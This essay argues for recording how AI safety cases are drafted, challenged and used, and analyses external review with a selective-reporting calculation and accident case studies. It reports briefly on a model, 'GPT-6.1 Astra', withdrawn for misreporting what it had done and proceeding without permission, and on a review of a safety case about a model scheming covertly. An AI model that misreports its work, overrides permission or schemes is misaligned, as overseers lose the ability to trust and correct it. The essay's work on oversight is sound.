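# Process records and the external review of AI safety cases

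## Safety cases, release decisions and two kinds of review

In a safety case, the people responsible for a system argue step by step, and with evidence, that it is safe enough for a stated use. British nuclear engineers first formally adopted the practice in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and other safety-critical industries followed. More recently, developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, have begun to use safety cases to explain why they think a model is safe enough to release. An outsider can read the finished argument and judge whether it holds. Whether developers should also record how they produced the argument, and show that record to outsiders, is a separate and less settled question.

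Suppose that two developers submit the same safety case, word for word. At Developer A, a team that had no part in the drafting spent a month looking for flaws in the argument, and the drafters rewrote it wherever that team found one. At Developer B, two engineers wrote the document over a weekend, after management had fixed the launch date. The difference matters to a reviewer, even though the same evidence supports the same conclusion in both cases. No reviewer checks every step of a long technical argument, and a month of hostile reading probably leaves fewer mistakes in the steps that the reviewer takes on trust.

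### The basic documents

AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, takes its definition of a safety case from a Ministry of Defence standard. A safety case must present a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" argument that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. An argument that a model is safe as a chatbot therefore does not show that the same model is safe with access to a company's servers.

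*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts and illustrates each with a hypothetical model. The objective defines "safe enough", which in the example means a chance below one in ten million per year that the model causes an event with a thousand or more deaths. The scope sets the conditions the case covers, such as access for anyone with a free online account. The argument links the objective to smaller claims, in this example that the model is not capable enough to do serious harm even if it tried. The evidence includes test results and expert judgements. The developer bears the burden of proof, because a reviewer starts by assuming that the system is unsafe. When Anthropic published some outline arguments in 2024, it wrote that a full safety case "could easily be hundreds of pages long".

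A risk report is a developer's written assessment of the risks of its models. It has a looser structure than a safety case but may serve as one.

A safety framework is a developer's own published policy on which risks it tests for and what it must do before release. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with one by December 2025 in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, commits the company to choosing which dangerous capabilities to track, setting thresholds for them and testing its models for those capabilities. A framework covers all of a company's frontier models, whereas a safety case covers one system in one setting. Buhl and colleagues add that a developer cannot make a safety case merely by showing that it followed its framework. It must also explain why following the framework keeps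 the risk acceptable, which means defending the thresholds.

A release decision is the decision to deploy a model, inside the company or to the public, with or without conditions. Internal use counts because employees may give a model access and authority that no customer would. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment) and a safety review that a model must pass before it moves to the next stage.

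### From first draft to decision

Developer A follows the advice of Buhl and colleagues and has a designated team sketch the argument of its safety case while the company is still planning the training run, so that it knows early what evidence it will need. One claim in the draft might be that the model cannot help an amateur carry out a serious cyberattack. Testers then try to get such help from the model and report what they find.

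The draft then goes through internal challenge, in which people in the company who did not write it criticise it. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, describes a scheme in which the writer sends the safety case to a red team, whose job is to attack it. The red team either returns it with objections or passes it to a decision-maker, who can also send it back. Each specific reason for doubting a claim or a step in the argument is called a defeater. For example, a challenger at Developer A might point out that the testers gave the model no internet connection, though customers will give it one. The writers can answer by running the test again with a connection, narrowing the claim, or explaining why the difference does not matter. Senior management then decides whether to release the model, release it with restrictions, or wait. After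 release, the team reopens the safety case when something undermines it, such as a new jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that defeats its safeguards.

An ethics board is a more independent challenger than an internal safety team but, as Buhl and colleagues note, it may have less time and less hands-on knowledge of the models.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run (the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward) continues. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, several senior managers should review the argument, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each should have a veto. The managers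 in charge of the run also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. One person could therefore be responsible for a run and hold a veto over it, which makes this review less independent than an attack on the safety case by a separate team.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that those guidelines do not extend beyond training. For the later stages, OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This wording does not specify which decisions go to either body.

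In September 2026 OpenAI dropped the planned launch of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and that it pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). A fuller public account would also include who objected first, whether anybody argued for a restricted release, and which test results would have changed the decision.

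### Merits, process and compliance

A reviewer can ask three different questions about a safety case. In a merits review, the reviewer asks whether the conclusion follows from sound evidence. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports a merits review of Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, that is, by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Part of the argument relied on tests of stealth. The reviewers judged that the results moderately supported the narrow claim that the model does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own test tasks. They found only weak support for the claim that matters, that the model lacks such stealth in deployment.

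In a process review, the reviewer asks whether the developer produced, challenged and used the safety case in a way likely to expose its errors. Barrett and colleagues also made a finding about process. They could not tell from the public documents whether DeepMind had relied on the safety case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had meant it only as exploratory research. Even flawless stealth tests would not have shown which. This finding only identifies something unclear, but a reader of published documents can seldom learn much more about process.

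A compliance review checks whether a company followed a stated rule, such as its own safety framework. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) comes close to one. It compares the terms OpenAI gave four outside assessors in November 2026 with the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September, and reports that the terms fell short. The reasoning has the same form as a compliance review, although a journalist rather than an auditor did the checking, and a public promise is looser than a clause in a safety framework. The result depends on which promise is checked. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi agrees that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge but finds it plausible that they satisfy OpenAI's commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement among AI companies.

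The two kinds of review can give different answers. A company can follow every line of a framework whose thresholds are too lax, and Developer B's weekend document may happen to be right. But merits and process are hard to separate, because some of the evidence in a safety case consists of failed attempts to find a problem. AISI observes that this evidence should be trusted only if there is reason to think the search was reliable, for instance that the red team was capable and had good incentives to succeed. Both developers could truthfully write that their red team found no way past the safeguards, even if Developer A's team worked for a month and Developer B's for an afternoon. A reviewer has to know how much work was done before weighing that statement as evidence.

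### What a process record could hold

A process record consists of documents made at the time that show how a safety case was drafted, challenged, changed and used in a decision. The timing matters because people who reconstruct a decision afterwards already know how it turned out. Even finished safety cases can be hard to review. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a paper on automating safety case reviews, repeats an older complaint that reviewers in other industries must do "industrial archaeology" to find a case's arguments and evidence. An objection raised in a meeting but never written down would be even harder to recover.

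The table lists seven things that a process record could contain, with what a reviewer might find at each of the two imaginary developers.

| Contents | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Dated drafts | Nine versions, the earliest from before training | One version, dated after the launch date was set |
| Authors and their incentives | Names, roles and reporting lines; the challengers report to a different manager | Two engineers whose bonuses depend on the launch |
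| Tests planned and dropped | Two dropped tests, with reasons | Two dropped tests, no reasons |
| Objections and how each was settled | A list, with the new test, narrower claim or reply that answered each one | Nothing |
| Unresolved dissent | One challenger's remaining doubt, in that person's words | Nothing |
| The decision-maker's reasons | Why the remaining doubt was acceptable, and on what conditions | A signature |
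| Changes after the decision | A log of new tools and safeguards, with a check of the safety case after each | Nothing |

The list of dropped tests is probably the entry whose absence matters most to someone who reads only the finished document. If a developer plans six tests, runs four and describes those four accurately, every sentence in the safety case can be true, yet readers will not know that two were dropped.

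The dates are relevant to a criticism that Feakins and colleagues make of AI safety cases in general. They argue that in established practice, a safety case accompanies a system from early development until it goes out of service, and influences its design. AI developers have tended to treat it as a justification for deployment, written once the model exists. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aerospace, where confidence comes from engineering decisions made throughout development as well as from test flights that end without a crash. A safety case written late risks becoming what safety engineers call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves a conclusion already reached. A series of dated drafts would at least show when the developer began working on the safety case.

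A blank list of objections could mean that the argument was excellent or that nobody looked for flaws. Only the entry on who the challengers were, and what they stood to gain or lose, helps a reviewer tell which.

Some of the tools for keeping such records already exist. According to The Indian Express, the same OpenAI guidelines recommend that developers keep transcripts of their AI agents' activity in write-once storage, so that nobody can alter them before an investigation. Nothing technical prevents a company from also storing its staff's drafts and objections this way.

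### Four degrees of access

The more access a developer gives, the more of this a reviewer can check. With the least access, a reviewer has only the public document and whatever else the company has published. Barrett and colleagues worked this way, apart from some brief contact with DeepMind. A reviewer in this position can test the logic, look up the cited sources and search for counterexamples, but cannot tell Developer A from Developer B.

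At the next level of access, the reviewer reads the unredacted document. Redaction is the removal of information from a document before others read it, and companies have legitimate reasons for it, including security and trade secrets. Barrett and colleagues recommend that a developer who withholds evidence disclose that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers under controlled conditions. Access to the unredacted document helps a merits review a good deal but does little for a process review, because the reviewer still sees only the finished text.

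With internal drafts, test plans and messages, and interviews with the people who wrote them, a reviewer could establish within days that Developer A's month of challenge took place. OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 offer roughly this kind of access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists saved versions of models from partway through training, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documentation and discussions with the staff responsible. According to Mother Jones, however, OpenAI will choose which employees one of the assessors, Apollo Research, may speak to. This is the weak point, because a reviewer who meets only the people who wrote a safety case will hear less about its faults than one who also meets the people who challenged it.

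At the highest degree, the reviewer has access close to an employee's and can search the company's systems without asking for each item. METR's stated ideal, which Mother Jones quotes, is access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee who studies similar questions. With this access, the reviewer can find an abandoned test plan that nobody thought to mention, or rerun an experiment with different settings. An "embedded evaluator" is an outside assessor who works within a company for a period with access to internal systems or staff. The term alone does not specify the degree of access, and an assessor who works in the company's offices may still see only what the company selects.

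An assessor with very wide access may still have to publish a report with little detail, and the public then has to trust the assessor's judgement instead of the developer's. *Question mark over AI giants' audits*, an opinion piece in the Financial Express, proposes always putting on record the reasons for any redaction and the existence of any material disagreement between company and evaluator.

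Apollo's terms, which thezvi quotes, are a partial solution. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if it establishes the finding independently or OpenAI supplies an attestation, which is a company's formal statement that a fact is true, given so that a reviewer may rely on it or publish it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Under similar terms, a reviewer at Developer B might hear about the weekend from one of the two engineers and believe the account, but be free to publish only that the company had declined to provide an attestation.

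## Arguments for and against recording how a safety case was made

The main argument for process records is that they can reveal tests that a finished safety case leaves out. How much the reported tests prove depends partly on how many others the developer ran. A calculation with illustrative numbers gives an idea of how large this effect can be.

### A worked example of selective reporting

Suppose a developer reports that three red-team exercises found nothing wrong with its model. Assume a safe model passes any one exercise with probability 0.9, since red teams sometimes raise false alarms, and a dangerous model passes with probability 0.3, since red teams sometimes miss problems. Assume also that the exercises are independent for a model of either type, so the result of one doesn't help predict the next.

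If the developer ran exactly three exercises, a safe model had a 0.9³ = 0.729 chance of passing them all and a dangerous one had a 0.3³ = 0.027 chance. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.729/0.027 = 27, meaning that three passes are 27 times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one. A reviewer who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should now put the probability that the model is safe at 27/28, or about 96%.

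Now suppose that the developer ran ten exercises and would have reported three clean ones as long as it had three to report. The sentence in the safety case is the same, but all the reviewer can infer from it is that the model passed at least three times out of ten. The binomial formula gives the chance of exactly k passes in ten exercises as C(10,k) × pᵏ × (1−p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, where p is the chance of passing one exercise and C(10,k) is the number of ways to choose which k exercises the model passes. For a dangerous model:

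- no passes: 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028
- one pass: 10 × 0.3 × 0.7⁹ ≈ 0.121
- two passes: 45 × 0.3² × 0.7⁸ ≈ 0.233

These add up to about 0.383, so the developer would get its three clean exercises about 62% of the time if the model were dangerous, and almost always if it were safe. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1/0.617, or 1.6, and the reviewer's probability that the model is safe should rise only from 50% to about 62%.

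The reviewer could judge the model's safety much better with the full list of results. Each pass multiplies the odds that the model is safe by three, and each failure divides them by seven. If the model also passed the seven unreported exercises, it is almost certainly safe. If it failed all seven, the odds are about 30,000 to one that it is dangerous.

Honest developers also lose credibility when reviewers cannot check whether every test was reported. Suppose the reviewer thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the developer ran ten exercises and picked three to report. Three clean results then raise the reviewer's confidence from 50% to only about 84%, even if the developer ran just three exercises and reported them all. A list of planned tests, dated before the first one began, would restore most of the lost confidence.

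The independence assumption favors the developer. Three exercises run by the same people with the same techniques tend to miss the same weakness. In the extreme case, where the first result determines the other two, three clean exercises provide no more evidence than one, and the reviewer should stop at 75%. To judge how close a real set of exercises comes to this, the reviewer has to know who ran them and how.

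Engineers can select results like this without meaning to deceive anyone. In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) studied the safety work done before four well-documented failures. They call it "double dipping" when people repeat an unfavourable test until it gives a favourable result. One of their cases is the 2010 blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which killed eleven people. The crew lowered the pressure in the drill pipe to check that the cement in the well was holding back the oil and gas. In each of the first three tests the pressure rose again, a sign that the cement had failed. The crew attributed the rise to surrounding pressure squeezing the pipe, ran a revised test on a different pipe, and accepted that one as a pass.

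NASA's calculations about the space shuttle had a similar flaw. Before the last flight of Columbia, which broke up on re-entry in 2003 after a piece of foam damaged its wing, a report put the chance of losing foam from the same area at 1%. The report omitted several known losses and counted flights on which nobody observed the foam as flights without a loss. A review during the accident investigation put the chance at 10%.

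### Whether anyone looked properly

The 0.3 in the example stands for the quality of the red team. If it were 0.8, for a weak team that misses most problems, three clean exercises, honestly reported, would raise the reviewer's confidence only from 50% to 59%. AISI's demand for reasons to trust a failed search therefore matters. AISI also wants safety case sketches to specify the limits placed on the red team, such as whether its members may try a jailbreak, see how the model responds and try again.

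The battery inspections for the Boeing 787 are an example of an unreliable search. GS Yuasa CT-scanned every lithium-ion battery it made for the aircraft, looking for debris and wrinkles inside the cells, and rejected fewer than one in a hundred. In January 2013, two batteries failed within ten days, one of them in flight. Rae and Alexander recount that investigators then found the scanners' resolution was too low to show either kind of defect. The clean scans were therefore almost no evidence that the batteries were free of these defects, and a reviewer could have learned this from the scanner settings without rescanning any batteries.

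Outside reviewers of AI models often cannot rerun a developer's tests. Many tests need more computing power and specialist skill than an outside firm has, as Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) note in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. With a process record, reviewers can still check who had the job of finding fault, how long those people had, what access they had to the model, and what the writers did with their objections. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends that safety cases have challengers whose explicit goal is to find flaws in the developer's reasoning, and a process record can show whether the developer appointed any.

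The reason for appointing them is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, is probably the best-known critic of safety cases on this ground. Her paper *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) defines a safety case narrowly, as an argument for why a system is safe. She thinks people who set out to write such an argument tend to collect the evidence for it and overlook the rest. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) summarises her criticisms and concludes that people writing a good safety case must also study why the system may be unsafe. Hobbs (2015) is more pessimistic, reporting in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have found it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of the bias.

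Peter Wilkinson, who regulated North Sea oil and gas for the British government in the 1990s, accepts Leveson's point about bias but thinks she neglects the remedy. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, he writes that British and Australian offshore regulators put so much emphasis on rigorous challenge because of this bias. Leveson doubts that this is enough. According to Andrew Rae, she has suggested that a regulator who reads a safety case slips into the mindset of the people who wrote it. Ladkin (2014), in the mailing-list thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, replied that if the bias were such a problem, the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs should suffer from it "in spades".

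GS Yuasa drove a steel nail through one cell of a Boeing 787 battery, saw no fire spread, and wrongly concluded from this single documented test that a short circuit in one cell would not reach the others. Thales, which designed the surrounding system, relied on that conclusion in its risk analysis, and Boeing relied on Thales. Three companies had already vouched for the result by the time engineers from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, read it, and none of the reviewers caught the mistake.

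Leveson and Wilkinson therefore agree that somebody has to challenge the argument, and differ over whether regulators can be relied on to do so. A process record would let a third party check whether anyone did in a given case. But Squair (2014), an engineer in the same mailing-list thread as Ladkin, wants a safety case treated like a scientific hypothesis, which others must challenge with independent methods and evidence before anyone accepts it. A process review produces no new evidence about the system, so by his standard it can only be second-best.

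### Warnings that disappear between drafts

Records may also preserve warnings that would otherwise be lost before reaching the decision-maker. In 2009 the Australian government began paying for home insulation as part of an economic stimulus. At a meeting in February, industry representatives told the officials in charge that people in New Zealand had died while installing foil insulation. The officials then held two risk workshops, hired consultants and wrote a risk register. Rae and Alexander found that concern about training and workplace safety shrank as this work went on, until the final register left both out. Four installers died within a year of the programme's launch, two of them electrocuted when they fixed foil insulation with metal staples. Only records of the meeting and successive versions of the project plan show that the officials had once known more than the final register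 included.

Something similar happened during Columbia's last flight, when a team of engineers used a modelling tool to estimate the damage from the foam. The tool predicted serious damage, but the engineers thought it exaggerated and, with considerable unease, judged the damage acceptable. Accounts of their findings conveyed less of this unease as they passed up to the mission's managers, who took the findings as confirmation that the foam strike did not matter. A safety case's author could lose a challenger's doubt in the same way when summarising it, which is a good reason to keep the doubt in the challenger's own words.

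Rae and Alexander count both episodes as "probative blindness", which they define as an activity that gives people confidence in safety out of proportion to what it reveals about real problems. The concept explains why a reviewer would want to see how a clean result was produced. But keeping and reviewing process records are also safety activities, and could produce the same unearned confidence.

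### A proposal for outside compliance reviews

Homewood and colleagues propose in some detail how an independent firm could check a developer's conduct through a compliance review. When they published the proposal in 2025, Anthropic and G42, an AI company based in the United Arab Emirates, had already committed to commissioning such reviews.

The reviewer's main difficulty is that frameworks contain vague promises. Homewood and colleagues suggest turning each promise into controls, which are specific practices that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. For instance, if a company promises to keep its safety case accurate after release, the controls might include naming two staff members to monitor it and holding a meeting about it after each release. The reviewer then tests a random selection of the controls.

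Finding a suitable reviewer is also difficult. The Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) know how to run a compliance review and handle secrets, but have little expertise in frontier AI. Firms that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, have that expertise but less experience with compliance reviews and secrets. Homewood and colleagues also consider consultants, lawyers, cybersecurity auditors and specialist AI auditors, and favour an accounting firm that hires technical experts as subcontractors. This is in tension with their advice to avoid reviewers who sell the company other services, including model evaluations, because the evaluation firms that know a company best are often those that already test its models.

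They sort the reviewer's sources of information into four tiers:

- **Structural:** public documents, organisation charts and board minutes.
- **Procedural:** internal reports, process documents and approval emails.
- **Operational:** staff interviews, message threads and meetings that the reviewer attends.
- **Technical:** test results, system logs and the models themselves.

The company also has to decide how much to publish, from nothing to a detailed report with planned follow-up. Homewood and colleagues combine these choices into three levels of ambition.

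| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | Big Four firm and experts in several fields |
| Information | Structural | Structural and procedural, with staff interviews | All four tiers |
| Standard | The framework as written | A short list of controls | A detailed list of controls |
| Made public | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
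| Shared privately | Nothing | A summary report | Detailed results |
| If the company falls short | No delay to its plans | Some actions wait until it complies in a few key areas | Some actions wait until it complies in more key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every year | Every year |

They believe that leading companies could already manage either of the two lower levels, but the gap between those levels is large for a process review. An accountant with only organisation charts and board minutes probably could not tell Developer A from Developer B, whereas a reviewer who can read internal reports and interview staff should easily see the difference. Even then, the public would learn only the overall result.

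If a company has promised to seek internal and external feedback on its reports, the reviewer can check whether it did. But a company that never promised to have its safety cases challenged can pass the review even if nobody challenged them.

A review requires fees for the reviewer, time from managers and interviewed staff, and lawyers to supervise which documents the reviewer sees. It also creates a security risk, since the reviewer may learn where a company's defences are weak. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services spotted a misconfiguration during a compliance review and later used it to access data from the bank Capital One. Logging every file a reviewer opens and keeping the most sensitive documents in a supervised room would lower the risk.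 A review may also uncover weaknesses that the company can repair.

### The objections

**Good process can lead to a false conclusion.** Buhl and colleagues insist that a safety case must be an argument that the system is safe enough, and that good testing practice does not establish this by itself. The Boeing 787's safety assessment included tests, a quantified risk analysis and several layers of review. The estimated rate of a battery cell venting smoke was less than once in ten billion flight hours, but two batteries failed in the first 52,000. Judges who review technical decisions face a related problem when they ask how far sound procedure can substitute for a sound result.

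Supporters of process records can concede most of this. They claim that good process makes errors less likely to survive, and a reviewer still has to examine the argument itself. The 787 also looks less like an example of good process on a closer reading, because a central assumption rested on one documented nail test. A reviewer who asked what each step could detect might have stopped at that test, but one who only checked that the steps were done would have passed the 787, much as the actual reviewers did. The objection succeeds against this second way of reviewing, which also takes less effort.

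**Developers can stage the record.** A company that hides seven failed exercises from its safety case can also leave them out of its process record. It can ask friendly colleagues for a few mild objections and log a thoughtful reply to each. The reviewer still faces a selection problem, because the company chooses which records to keep. Honest staff can distort the record too. Homewood and colleagues warn of "review-time behavior", in which employees change their habits when they expect a reviewer.

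The reply is that a false record is harder to produce than a selective report. Seven hidden exercises leave traces in system logs, calendars and the memories of those who took part, and a reviewer with access to several of these can compare them. Cross-checking does not have to catch every false record to be useful. In the worked example, a reviewer who put the chance of hidden tests at one in five was only 84% confident after three clean results. If cross-checking cuts that chance to one in fifty, the same results raise the reviewer's confidence to 95%. A reviewer who sees only documents the company has selected has little reason to lower the estimate. To address behaviour during reviews, Homewood and colleagues suggest timing reviews to coincide with major releases, when a company would want its staff to be on their best behaviour anyway.

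**Requiring companies to record dissent could reduce the amount that reviewers see.** An engineer's written warning that a model is unsafe may help prove negligence in court if the company releases the model and someone is hurt. Staff may also fear retaliation, worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement, or want the launch to go ahead because their pay depends on it. Homewood and colleagues expect some employees to censor themselves or move sensitive conversations to channels that leave no trace.

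Private interviews, anonymous surveys, whistleblower protection and clear advice on what confidentiality agreements allow would all help. A company could also have a law firm conduct the review, since legal privilege protects communications between lawyers and clients in many jurisdictions. But privilege would keep those communications from the public too, which sacrifices part of the record's purpose. Interviews are less useful when the company restricts what a reviewer can publish from them, as OpenAI's terms for Apollo do.

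A written objection with a reasoned answer might also help a company in court, because it shows that somebody took the danger seriously. But it helps little if the answer was poor, and an engineer deciding whether to send a message cannot know in advance how good the answer will be. Of all the arguments against keeping records, this one seems the hardest to answer. The remedies have all been tried elsewhere, but none removes the basic reason to keep quiet, which is that an opposing lawyer may one day read a candid sentence aloud.

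**Paperwork displaces safety work.** *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, from the MIT Energy Initiative, describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but spend little time making it safe. Leveson's *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* lists a focus on compliance among the reasons safety efforts are often poor value. In the first months of the Australian insulation programme, auditors inspected fewer than 1% of installations and mostly examined paperwork for signs of fraud, while untrained installers worked near live wiring.

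Much of a process record already exists as drafts, messages and test logs, which a company only has to keep. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems*, propose software that would update a safety case after each round of testing and keep the earlier versions. The company would then mainly need to write replies to objections and reasons for its decisions. Replying to a serious objection is arguably safety work, since a writer who cannot find a reply has learned something about the model. Record-keeping is more likely to become an empty ritual when a rule prescribes how many objections a company must log or what form they take.

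**Small developers pay proportionately more.** Part of the cost of an outside review doesn't depend on its scope, and Homewood and colleagues accept that it may be too much for companies with small budgets. A rule could exempt them or ask for less. Buhl and colleagues point out that frontier development is so expensive that the few companies doing it can probably afford to comply with safety case requirements, and that templates and shared guidance reduce the cost of documentation. Keeping dated drafts and a list of planned tests costs very little. A small company could reasonably start with those and leave the outside review until its models are more capable.

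### What each side should accept as evidence

Statistics are unlikely to settle the matter, so the argument has to rely on individual cases. According to Buhl and colleagues, there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do. Process records for AI are newer still. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins regard confirmation bias as a credible criticism of safety cases but say that some other criticisms rest on false premises. Leveson has written that offshore oil and some other industries that use safety cases have had "much higher accident rates". Wilkinson replies that she gives no source and that the published North Sea data do not support her claim. He adds that major accidents are rare and that it is hard to prove a safety case prevented one.

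Supporters of process records should be able to name an error, a dropped test or an unanswered objection that a reviewer found in the record and could not have found in the finished document. A problem found before the release would be stronger evidence, because almost any warning looks obvious after an accident. Supporters should also accept that it would count against them if reviewers with full access missed a serious flaw, or if outsiders found the decisive one from published text alone. Critics of Google DeepMind's safety case came close to doing the latter when they questioned its stealth tests.

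Sceptics should think better of process records if a recorded objection has changed a release decision or an outside reviewer's conclusion. They could fairly ask for evidence that staff kept writing candidly after learning that outsiders would read what they wrote. A single bad outcome after a careful process should not persuade them that process is worthless, because supporters claim only that it makes good outcomes more likely.

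The usefulness of a record also depends on how the case went wrong. Rae and Alexander distinguish between activities that misled people, tests that nobody ran, and warnings that people believed but did not act on. A list of planned tests would help a reviewer notice that one was not run. If managers understood a danger and went ahead anyway, a record of dissent could show what they knew, but it would not have stopped them. When a test has misled everyone involved, the record helps only if the reviewer is more sceptical than the people who kept it.

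Rae and Alexander chose their cases because investigators had examined them in depth, and such investigations follow disasters. Nobody held an inquiry into projects where equally poor safety work didn't lead to a disaster, or where a challenger's objection led to a quiet redesign.

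## The Nimrod and Boeing 737 MAX safety assessments

After the Nimrod and Boeing 737 MAX crashes, investigators could compare each aircraft's finished safety assessment with the records of how people had made it. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346. Outside reviewers had accepted both assessments. The Nimrod's reviewers signed off reports without reading them properly, although they could have. Boeing's regulator knew too little about one part of the 737 MAX to ask the right questions.

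### The Nimrod safety case

The British government appointed Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate the loss of XV230. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he traced the fire to three design changes. Hawker Siddeley fitted a hot-air duct in about 1969, and British Aerospace added more hot-air equipment in about 1979 and permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989. Fuel that overflowed during refuelling could then reach pipes at 400 degrees, in a part of the fuselage without automatic fire suppression.

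Regulations introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for every military aircraft. BAE Systems, the successor to the Nimrod's manufacturers, carried out the first two of the three phases of the Nimrod's safety case. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team, which was responsible for keeping the fleet fit to fly, carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

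In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) described the Nimrod safety case as entirely outsourced to the manufacturers. His review is more precise, and the difference matters because the ministry's own team gave the fatal hazard its final rating.

Many of those involved assumed from the start that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Haddon-Cave found that this assumption made the safety case a box-ticking exercise (executive summary of the review, reprinted by a training company as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*). The 30 years were weaker evidence than they seemed, because for most of that time the aircraft lacked the permanent refuelling equipment, and the air force began to fly it much more heavily only in the late 1990s. Crews had reported fuel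 leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, but people came to regard them as normal.

The crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, might have corrected the assumption, but none of them helped draw up the safety case and very few knew it existed.

BAE Systems presented its work to the project team and QinetiQ at meetings in 2004. It had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". These groups overlapped, and H73, the risk of fire from the hot-air duct, was in both. For many of the open hazards, BAE Systems had written only a vague recommendation for further work.

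BAE Systems' representatives gave the impression that the Nimrod safety case was complete. Haddon-Cave concluded that the company deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open or unclassified. He added in his speech that the safety case was signed off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

QinetiQ never clarified what its role as independent adviser involved. It sent someone to the crucial meeting who was inadequately briefed and asked no intelligent questions, and it later signed off the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports. The project team, which had put a fairly junior person in charge of the safety case, also signed off without reading the reports carefully.

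The project team then decided how to handle the hazards that BAE Systems had left unresolved, and it rated H73 "Tolerable". In November 2004, during work on the safety case, a hot-air duct of the kind involved in H73 ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. The rupture was a defeater for any claim that the ducts were safe, and Haddon-Cave thought it should have been a "wake up call".

The project team was also under pressure to save money. Its part of the ministry had a target of cutting costs by 20% in five years. The team's leader told Haddon-Cave that he had at times felt "abandoned" after a reorganisation removed a tier of senior officers above him. Haddon-Cave accepted that these pressures partly explained the team's failures but did not think they excused them.

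### The records that could have exposed the failures

For each failure, the table lists a record that could have exposed it and what the people entitled to ask for that record did.

| Failure | Record that could have exposed it | Who could have asked | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| People assumed that the aircraft was safe | The written brief and the first drafts of the hazard analysis | Project team, QinetiQ | Did not challenge the assumption |
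| Operators had no part in the work | A list of contributors | Project team, QinetiQ | The project team failed to involve operators adequately |
| Many hazards remained open or unclassified | BAE Systems' reports, with the status of each hazard | Project team, QinetiQ | The project team did not read them carefully; QinetiQ did not read them |
| BAE Systems gave a misleading account at handover | Minutes of the meetings, set beside the list of hazards | Project team, QinetiQ | Accepted the account |
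| QinetiQ signed without reading the reports | A note of what its staff had read and asked | Project team | Failed to appoint an independent safety adviser properly |
| The project team rated H73 "Tolerable" | Written reasons for the rating | Senior officers | Exercised too little oversight |

The third row is the most damaging to the reviewers because the status of the hazards was in reports that BAE Systems had written for its customer. Reviewers could have found it without interviews or access to internal messages. Even after a misleading presentation, a reviewer who checked the list would have seen that the work was incomplete.

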